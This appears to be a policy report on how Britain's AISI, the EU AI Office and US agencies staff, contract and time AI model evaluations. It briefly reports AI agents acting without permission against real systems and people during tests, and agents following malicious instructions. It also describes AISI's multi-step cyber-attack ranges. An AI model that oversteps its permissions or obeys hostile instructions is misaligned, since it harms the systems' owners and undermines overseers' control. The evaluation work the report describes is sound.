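AISI wrote Inspect, software for testing AI models, and lets anyone use it. Its cyber team builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can try to attack without touching a real one. The team also has a collection of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

AISI also buys tests. In October 2024 it gave the company Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations. The aim was to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). The contract ended in March 2025. Hack The Box, a cyber security training company, won a £590,500 contract to design cyber ranges that imitate critical national infrastructure, according to *Cyber Evaluations*, a listing on the contract-tracking website Stotles. A similar contract for company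 networks was worth £999,600, according to the government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2025).

The Hack The Box ranges had to be compatible with Inspect, so AISI can run them on each new model without going back to the company. The NRC depends more on the laboratories that maintain its accident codes. AISI developed the shared software itself and bought the parts that plug into it, which a buyer can do only if its staff can write such software.

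AISI's largest contract of this kind is with the research organization Rethink Priorities UK, for research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities. It was initially worth £2.5 million and could grow to £5 million, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). A six-month, £348,959 project to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure began in January 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2026). Together, the five contracts were initially worth about £6.7 million, roughly a tenth of one year's budget, though AISI has others. AISI also awards grants through schemes such as the Challenge Fund, which offers researchers between £50,000 and £200,000, according to DSIT (2025), and the total for grants is more than £15 million.

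AISI has bought most of this through a dynamic purchasing system, which under British procurement law is a list of approved suppliers that newcomers can join at any time. The Rethink Priorities contract attracted 18 bids, compared with three to five for each lot of ONR's framework. In January 2025 DSIT was considering a separate framework for AISI's research, worth £19.5 million over three years, that would have covered fields from chemistry and biology to persuasion and criminology (*AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, 2025). A year later AISI was still buying from the open list, which doesn't require anyone to predict years ahead which skills the tests will need.

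Britain divides the work much as its nuclear regulator does, keeping judgement in-house and contracting for specialist help. DSIT also pays a government laboratory, though not to test particular models. According to a 2026 contract notice, it is paying the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million to run a Centre for AI Measurement, which will develop good practice and performance measures for AI systems.

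### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The New York Times. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

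One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In such tests, software around the model lets it type commands, read the output and try again. Because the steps depend on each other, a model that is good at isolated puzzles may still get stuck halfway. After breaking into one computer, for example, it must find the passwords or weaknesses that lead to the next. AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the whole attack much faster than a person.

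Security experts cited the findings widely. They also gave other people with networks to defend a check on Anthropic's claims from someone who wasn't selling the model. The simulation still falls short of a real attack, in which a company may have staff who notice and shut out an intruder. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of several is also less dangerous than one that always succeeds. The headline comparison with a human hacker doesn't show how the model would do against such staff or how often it succeeds.

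AISI could publish so quickly because it already had the staff, the software and almost certainly the range. It probably also had the model before the announcement, so the testing may have taken longer than six days. A government that had to hire a contractor first would have struggled to keep up. In AISI's own contracts, the shortest gap between the deadline for bids and the start of work was 12 days. Building ranges and running agents also takes skill, and mistakes can do harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AISI was one of three organizations to report in July 2026 that agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests.

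The result did not lead to a regulatory decision. Anthropic had already chosen to restrict Mythos. If the company had wanted to sell the model to everyone, AISI could only have published its findings, warned ministers and tried to persuade Anthropic not to. The European AI Office did not receive Mythos for testing, even though it was about to gain powers that AISI has never had.

### Legal powers in Brussels

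The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risks themselves. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

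Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, require it to reduce a risk, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nuclear regulators such as ONR and the NRC license a reactor before anyone can run it, and they can raise objections during the years of design and construction. A developer needs no licence from the AI Office to release a model, so the office may start its evaluation when the public is already using it. A recall works if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but the developer can't get back copies that people have downloaded.

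It is also unclear how far the powers apply to a model such as Mythos, which its developer withholds from general sale. The Commission complains in its plan that companies outside the EU decide, with little transparency, who gets access to the most capable models. It intends to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers should give European organizations access for cyber security work, but the guidance will create no new obligations.

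A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. It can alert them to systemic risks, help decide which models fall under the stricter rules, and contribute to testing methods, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), two of whose research leaders are members. The panel's members have other jobs, as did those of the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. That committee could criticize an application but had no staff to run the experiments that would have settled the argument. The panel could have the same difficulty unless the AI Office or its contractors can test the concerns it raises.

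The AI Office has some testers of its own. In 2025 it and two other members of an international network of AI safety institutes ran the cyber security tests of AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This suggests that the office can run a complicated test itself, though a joint exercise between friendly institutes is very different from investigating a company that disputes the findings.

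### Six lots for the AI Office

The AI Office sought contractors for much of its technical work. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five of them each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks to society. In each of these five, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might occur and what test result should count as alarming. It then builds new tests that only the Commission can see, adapts existing public ones, and writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk. It also runs difficult evaluations at the office's request and reports regularly on new models and methods.

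The private tests are valuable because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and then get a good score that means little. Besides collecting evidence, the contractors help to choose the dangers, write the tests and set the thresholds, so the AI Office judges results within limits its suppliers helped to set. The office has a say because the workshops are joint, but its influence depends on how many people it can send who know the subject as well as the contractor does.

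The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents. Britain developed its own equivalent, Inspect. If the AI Office comes to depend on a contractor for the software as well as the tests, it will be closer to the position of the NRC, which relies on contractors for its accident codes, and changing supplier may be expensive.

The six lots were worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the CBRN and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each and the cyber offence lot at €2 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

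In February 2026 FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, announced that it would lead the consortium for the CBRN lot for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, a French risk-modelling group, with three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The sociotechnical work went to the consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Technopolis should therefore know the rules well, but it may be less likely than other suppliers to notice gaps in them.

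If all the lots in the EU tender last three years, they cost about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of AISI's budget. That figure excludes the AI Office's own staff, but the gap is still large. AISI's contract with Rethink Priorities alone could be worth more than half as much as the tender.

The AI Office also took longer to get started. The table compares its tender with three of AISI's contracts and with the ONR job described earlier, which ONR placed under a framework already in force.

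| Contract | Value | Bids due | Start or announcement | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, evaluation fund | £2.3 million | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024, start | 12 |
| AISI, risks in infrastructure | £348,959 | 5 December 2025 | 5 January 2026, start | 31 |
| ONR, job under a framework | £183,354 | 19 September 2019 | 1 November 2019, start | 43 |
| AISI, company-network ranges | £999,600 | 20 December 2024 | 13 March 2025, start | 83 |
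| AI Office, six lots | €9.08 million | 25 August 2025 | 2 February 2026, CBRN winner announced | 161 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, whose tender was much bigger and only has to be run once. Now that the contracts exist, the office can request an evaluation without a new competition, as ONR does under its framework. But the risk categories are fixed for the length of the contracts, and the office will need the contractors' regular briefings to learn of new dangers that no lot covers.

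Among nuclear regulators, the AI Office most resembles the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the NRC can buy expertise from long-established government laboratories. The AI Office relies on small non-profits and consultancies hired on contracts of a few years, and no public body is responsible for keeping them running between contracts.

Other governments use the same suppliers. SecureBio had already won a contract from the US centre to develop biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). AISI hired SaferAI in October 2025 to review its risk assessment methods, and according to a contract notice SaferAI was the only bidder, for technical reasons. Shared suppliers can make results easier to compare between countries, but three governments could also miss the same danger because they rely on the same few people.

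### A European evaluation body by 2027

Most of the leading organizations that test models before release are outside the EU, according to the European Commission's action plan. The Commission calls it urgent to have some of this expertise inside the EU, and it will invite bids to set up what it calls an EU evaluation capacity. It expects this body to be working in 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The body must cover cybersecurity and may also test for risks in areas such as biotechnology.

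The new body's main purpose is to give developers the option of a European independent evaluator, and it would not be a European version of AISI. The code of practice calls for developers to use qualified external evaluators as well as their own staff, and to pass the resulting reports to the AI Office. The new body would test a model and assess how well the developer had reduced its risks. The results would help the developer comply with the Act, but the body would not certify that the model complies.

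This is closer to the Slovenian system, in which the company under review chooses and pays its assessor, than to the French or German one. The European body's independence may be even harder to protect, because the Commission also wants it to support the AI Office's regulatory work. It could test a model for a developer and later advise the office on whether that developer had done enough. GRS in Germany has a clearer role, because its main job is to advise regulators.

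The Commission could reduce the conflict by paying for the tests itself or by not letting developers choose their evaluator. It could settle this in the criteria it plans to propose for external evaluators. Until the new body is ready, the AI Office can rely on its powers, its own staff, the panel and the six lots. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has also invited projects to develop evaluation methods that the office could use, according to Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04*. However, research projects seldom produce results in time to test a particular model.

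### Institutes in universities and research agencies

Other governments have put their testers in research organizations. Singapore's institute is at Nanyang Technological University, Japan's is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea's is in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. These institutes are more like the external support organizations of nuclear regulation than AISI is, because they can draw on their hosts' researchers and are a step further from ministers.

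Moving testers out of a ministry does not give anyone the power to act on their results. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own, and found that almost no evaluation body had that power. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

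## AI testing in the United States

The US government has several groups of testers in different departments, and none has a general legal power to make developers hand over their models. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests models by agreement with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, assesses how well models can hack. Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories have tested models for information about nuclear weapons. Private organizations write some of the government's test questions.

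The United States therefore uses all three staffing models at once. The NSA follows the in-house model, since its director acts on assessments the agency helps make. The laboratories and private organizations work under contracts or research agreements. The Commerce centre comes closest to a separate expert agency because it advises and leaves decisions to others, but legally it is only a unit of the department's standards institute.

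| Tester | Subject | Employer of the experts | Tie to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's centre | Cyber, biology, chemistry and other security risks | Federal government | Part of the standards institute |
| NSA | Cyber capabilities | Federal government | Part of the Defense Department |
| Energy Department's laboratories | Nuclear weapons, some biology | Mostly the contractors that run the laboratories | Government-owned |
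| Scale AI | Chemistry | A private company | Research agreement with the centre |
| SecureBio | Biology | A non-profit | Contract with the centre |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Model safety and internal controls | Auditing firms that the developers hire | None |

### A centre with three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards and does not license AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Congress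 has never formally authorized the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a commerce secretary can rename or reorganize it without a congressional vote.

The centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much as AISI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office.

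Developers have nevertheless kept signing agreements with the centre. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that in spring 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five. Under the agreements, the centre can evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. In late 2024, the centre and AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and then OpenAI's o1, for their abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development.

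The centre doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In autumn 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Such comparisons serve one of its stated aims, informing the government about international competition in AI.

By spring 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The number is a poor measure of how thorough they were. If the budget was $10 million a year throughout, the centre could have spent an average of at most about $400,000 per evaluation since August 2024, even if it had done nothing else. AISI paid more than that for each of its two sets of simulated networks.

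Testing has also become harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Testers used to check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They could miss a serious mistake along the way unless they read every step, which takes far more time.

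### A chemistry test from Scale AI

Scale AI, which builds tests and testing software for businesses and governments, agreed in February 2025 to develop evaluations with the centre. The first was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that people could use for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject, experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models.

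The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent of the time. They often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was. Even when a model recognized that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The finding about refusals is more directly useful than the scores because it concerns what a model does after it has detected the problem. A developer could act on it without knowing how closely the questions resemble real weapons work.

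The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but can't pay its partner. This suits the centre, which has very little money, but it also means the centre can't order another test from Scale the way the NRC orders tests from a national laboratory. It has to find subjects that Scale wants to work on too. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about, but that the government had to analyse the results and make the decisions.

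Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. The centre would have good reason to ask Scale about its ties to Meta, as the NRC asks its laboratories about their other customers.

In July 2026, NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### The taskforce and the weapons laboratories

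The centre can't employ specialists in every kind of weapon on $10 million a year, so it borrows them from other agencies. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, chaired by the centre. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber security agency; and the National Institutes of Health, part of the health department. The members were to share expertise and equipment, and to work together on developing test methods and carrying out assessments in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security and in military uses.

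Unlike the French institute and the British regulator, the centre brings together experts whose own departments employ them, pay them and set their priorities. This arrangement is cheap and can give the centre a week with a nuclear weapons designer it could never hire. It is also fragile, because a department that is short of staff can call its people back.

The Energy Department's laboratories have also worked directly with developers. From April 2024 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude models for information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had then worked with the agency and the laboratories to develop a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The company and its partners reported that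 the classifier was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when almost all users are students or merely curious.

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, best known for designing nuclear weapons, also has a biology programme. In July 2024, the laboratory and OpenAI announced a study of whether a model that can see and hear could help people do ordinary laboratory tasks, such as growing cells. Such a study tests the real danger more directly than a list of questions does, because much of the difficulty in biology is in the hands-on work.

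In both cases the government supplied the expertise and the developer supplied the model, and a developer could use the results to improve its safeguards. This differs from the service the NRC buys, because the scientists worked in partnership with the company whose product they were testing.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 sets up a second testing arrangement, limited to hacking and led by security agencies. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the homeland security department's cyber agency 60 days to design it. NIST, the centre's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

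The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public release. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that organizations such as operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool.

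All of this is voluntary. Section 3 also bars anyone from reading it as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits what officials can do under the section, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating a licence.

The NSA's decision therefore has much less legal effect than the NRC's decision on a reactor. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, and one whose model crosses the threshold can still release it. The decision's practical effect may be larger than its legal effect, because the administration has put pressure on developers outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In September it also reportedly instructed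 OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models. A company under such pressure has less protection than an applicant for a nuclear licence, who can read the requirements and appeal.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also pointed to gaps in the order itself. Major developers might decline to take part, the threshold might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order left officials to define "covered frontier model" and provided no new money. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and storing those details in federal systems would attract spies.

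Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that tells security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA is therefore both a judge and a prospective user of these models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a stronger version of this conflict of interest, but an agency that wants a powerful hacking tool for its own work may not be impartial about how widely others should have it.

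### The framework of August 2026

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework covers assessments of a model's offensive cyber capabilities before its wider release. It was finished a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, but the tests address what a model can do in an attack, not whether it will stay within its instructions.

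Later that month the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Without those names, outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers most frontier models or only a few.

The centre had been testing cyber capabilities under its own agreements, but the NSA now has the formal power to decide which models matter in that field. The order provides nothing similar for biology, chemistry or loss of control, where testing still depends on the centre, its borrowed specialists and the developers' consent.

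### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He said its remit includes the government's dealings with companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

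It is not a testing body, but it matters to testing because it looks after the accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies heavily on internal and external auditors. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

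Under this arrangement, the developer hires its own examiner, as a Slovenian licence holder does, but no regulator accredits the auditors or makes the final decision. In the Associated Press report on the centre, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role would remain for government testing if companies are encouraged to build internal evaluation systems or hire outside firms.

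One answer is that the government can test for things auditors can't, such as a model's knowledge of secret weapons designs, and can check the auditors' work. Checking that work requires a body with enough staff to repeat some of it. The centre is the obvious candidate, but $10 million would not pay for much of this.

### Where Congress would put the testers

Members of Congress have proposed at least three arrangements for testing. Some proposals would place testing in the Energy Department, others would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers, and the newest would send government testers into AI companies.

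The clearest proposal for giving AI testing to the Energy Department is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The department would run an evaluation programme that could include classified tests, and developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A poor result would not in itself block a release, because the bill only requires developers to submit to the tests.

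Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs have proposed a narrower version, the ATOMIC Act, which would have the national laboratories test models for nuclear risks. It would require companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years to give secure access, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The programme would last seven years and report to Congress annually.

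The laboratories already have cleared scientists, secure buildings and large computers, so these proposals would avoid years of construction and recruitment. The objection is that the Energy Department also promotes AI, and the NRC was created because one agency was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, aims to speed up science with AI, and leading developers are partners in it. The department would therefore be testing products that it needs for its own programme.

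The second approach relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against stated criteria. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would give the centre a basis in law and authorize up to $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. It would also make the centre the main licensor of IVOs that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

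Obernolte and Trahan included the idea in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill they introduced on 23 July that sets duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department would check every six months whether large developers were adequately reducing catastrophic risks.

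Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO idea and campaigns for it, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law, and that the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves unreliable. The first point is persuasive while the methods are so new. The second is weaker for rare disasters, because a verifier could be careless for years before an accident exposed it. The government would need to be able to check the verifiers' work before then, as what the nuclear industry calls an intelligent customer, even though it wouldn't be paying for the work.

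Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. According to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

Two other proposals appeared by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter that welcomes both, compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on IVOs for testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, government evaluators would work inside the companies, as the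 NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. They would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

| Proposal | Who would test | What developers would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Take part before release | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
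| ATOMIC Act | National laboratories, for nuclear risks | Give access and technical information | Introduced, not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | IVOs, licensed mainly by the centre | Undergo assessment for catastrophic risk | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | IVOs, licensed through the Commerce Department | Undergo assessment every six months | Introduced July 2026, since revised |
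| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Get approval before release | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Any of the bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

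Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 56 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes there and Trump can veto them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that bipartisan bills will have the best chance. Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed standards written by NIST and continuous testing by both government and independent experts, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her proposal leaves room for either IVOs or federal testers.

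Some states have already turned to private verifiers. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California adopted a scheme for designating IVOs in September, but developers don't have to use them. If Congress does nothing, the first people in the US legally required to examine frontier developers every year may be private auditors working under Illinois law, with no federal licence and no access to the NSA's benchmark.

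## Keeping pace with new models

In the year to June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship model about every two months. The evidence that frontier models change quickly is strong, but a government can have testers ready for the next model without employing them directly. The argument that only in-house testers can keep up is that models change every few weeks, so test results soon go out of date, and that a contract takes months to arrange, but contracts vary much more than this assumes.

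### How fast models and tests wear out

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, and none after GPT-4 lasted 100 days. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. If it counted only clear improvements, several leads would be moderately longer.

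Releases matter more to a testing body than changes in which model leads, because a model can need testing without taking the lead. Epoch's list includes six numbered GPT releases between August 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Over about ten months, Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus and then Claude Fable 5. Rivals also release models close together. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 came out a week after Claude Opus 4.7 in April.

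Hard tests don't stay hard for long either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, soon stopped making progress on AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, however much computing it had. By the following spring, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish both of AISI's cyber ranges. In June 2026 Epoch and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, launched MirrorCode, which asks a model to rebuild real programs from scratch. Two weeks later, the best model was scoring 56 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Forecasts go out of date too. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, about half the time it had estimated the previous November.

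Nuclear regulators have far more time than AI testers. British regulators took about five years to assess the EPR, roughly a twelfth of its 60-year service life. A 30-day test of an AI model takes up more than half of the seven weeks that the median leading model stays on top. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since people go on using a model after a better one appears. But nuclear regulators also set the schedule, because a company can't build a reactor until they agree. AI developers decide how long testers get, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of "razor-thin" turnaround times for outside evaluators.

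### Results expire sooner than tools

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the model version that evaluators tested, and that a new version needs a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

The same tests can be used on many models. AISI has a standard set of about 70 short cyber tasks, which it ran on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Testing an eleventh mostly means rerunning the software and reading the results. The government therefore needs to repeat tests quickly more than it needs to invent them quickly, although someone has to replace tasks that have become too easy.

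### How long a contract takes

Large new contracts do take a long time to award. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) covered the AI Office's tender on 2 May 2025, and the winner of the weapons lot announced its selection nine months later. In the United States, GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) found that the median time from the Defense Department's request for offers to its award of a contract rose from 185 days in 2019 to 255 in 2022 for contracts and orders worth $50 million or more. For those worth between $250,000 and $50 million, the median fell from 36 days to 29. Nearly all the contracts that AI testing bodies have signed so far are in the smaller range.

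British practice is less predictable. AISI has placed many of its orders with suppliers on an approved list, and five of these orders took between 12 and 153 days from the bid deadline to the start of work. Work on a £545,000 contract to build capture-the-flag tasks began after 103 days, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The slowest, at 153 days, was a £692,955 series of experiments on how much AI helps people carry out cyber attacks, also listed on Contracts Finder. Contract size doesn't explain the delays, since the fastest, at 12 days, was for outside evaluations that DSIT listed at up to £5.3 million.

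Governments can award some contracts without a competition. DSIT announced on 23 April 2025 that it intended to directly award a £720,000 contract for the team that writes the International AI Safety Report, and it could sign the contract from 2 June, according to Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025). Find Tender's *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services* (2026) shows that an urgent extension of security support for AISI took 20 days from first notice to contract details.

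| Route | Example | What the figure measures | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New competitive contract | EU AI Office, €9 million | Report of the tender to announcement of a winner | 276 |
| Large contract or order | US Defense Department, 2022 | Request for offers to award, median | 255 |
| Order from an approved list | AISI, five contracts | Bid deadline to start, median | 83 |
| Direct award | DSIT, safety report | First notice to earliest signature | 40 |
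| Smaller contract or order | US Defense Department, 2022 | Request for offers to award, median | 29 |
| Laboratory order under an existing agreement | NRC | Rough estimate | 30 |
| In-house team | AISI | No contract needed | 0 |

The laboratory figure is a guess based on the Defense Department's smaller orders. The NRC can use a national laboratory without a tender, but it still has to justify and negotiate each order.

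All the contract figures exclude preparation time. The Interior Business Center, a contracting office in the US Interior Department, starts counting when the contracting officer accepts a complete package. By then the customer has written the specification, estimated the cost and researched the market. An in-house team also has to plan, but it can change its plan soon after starting work without amending an agreement.

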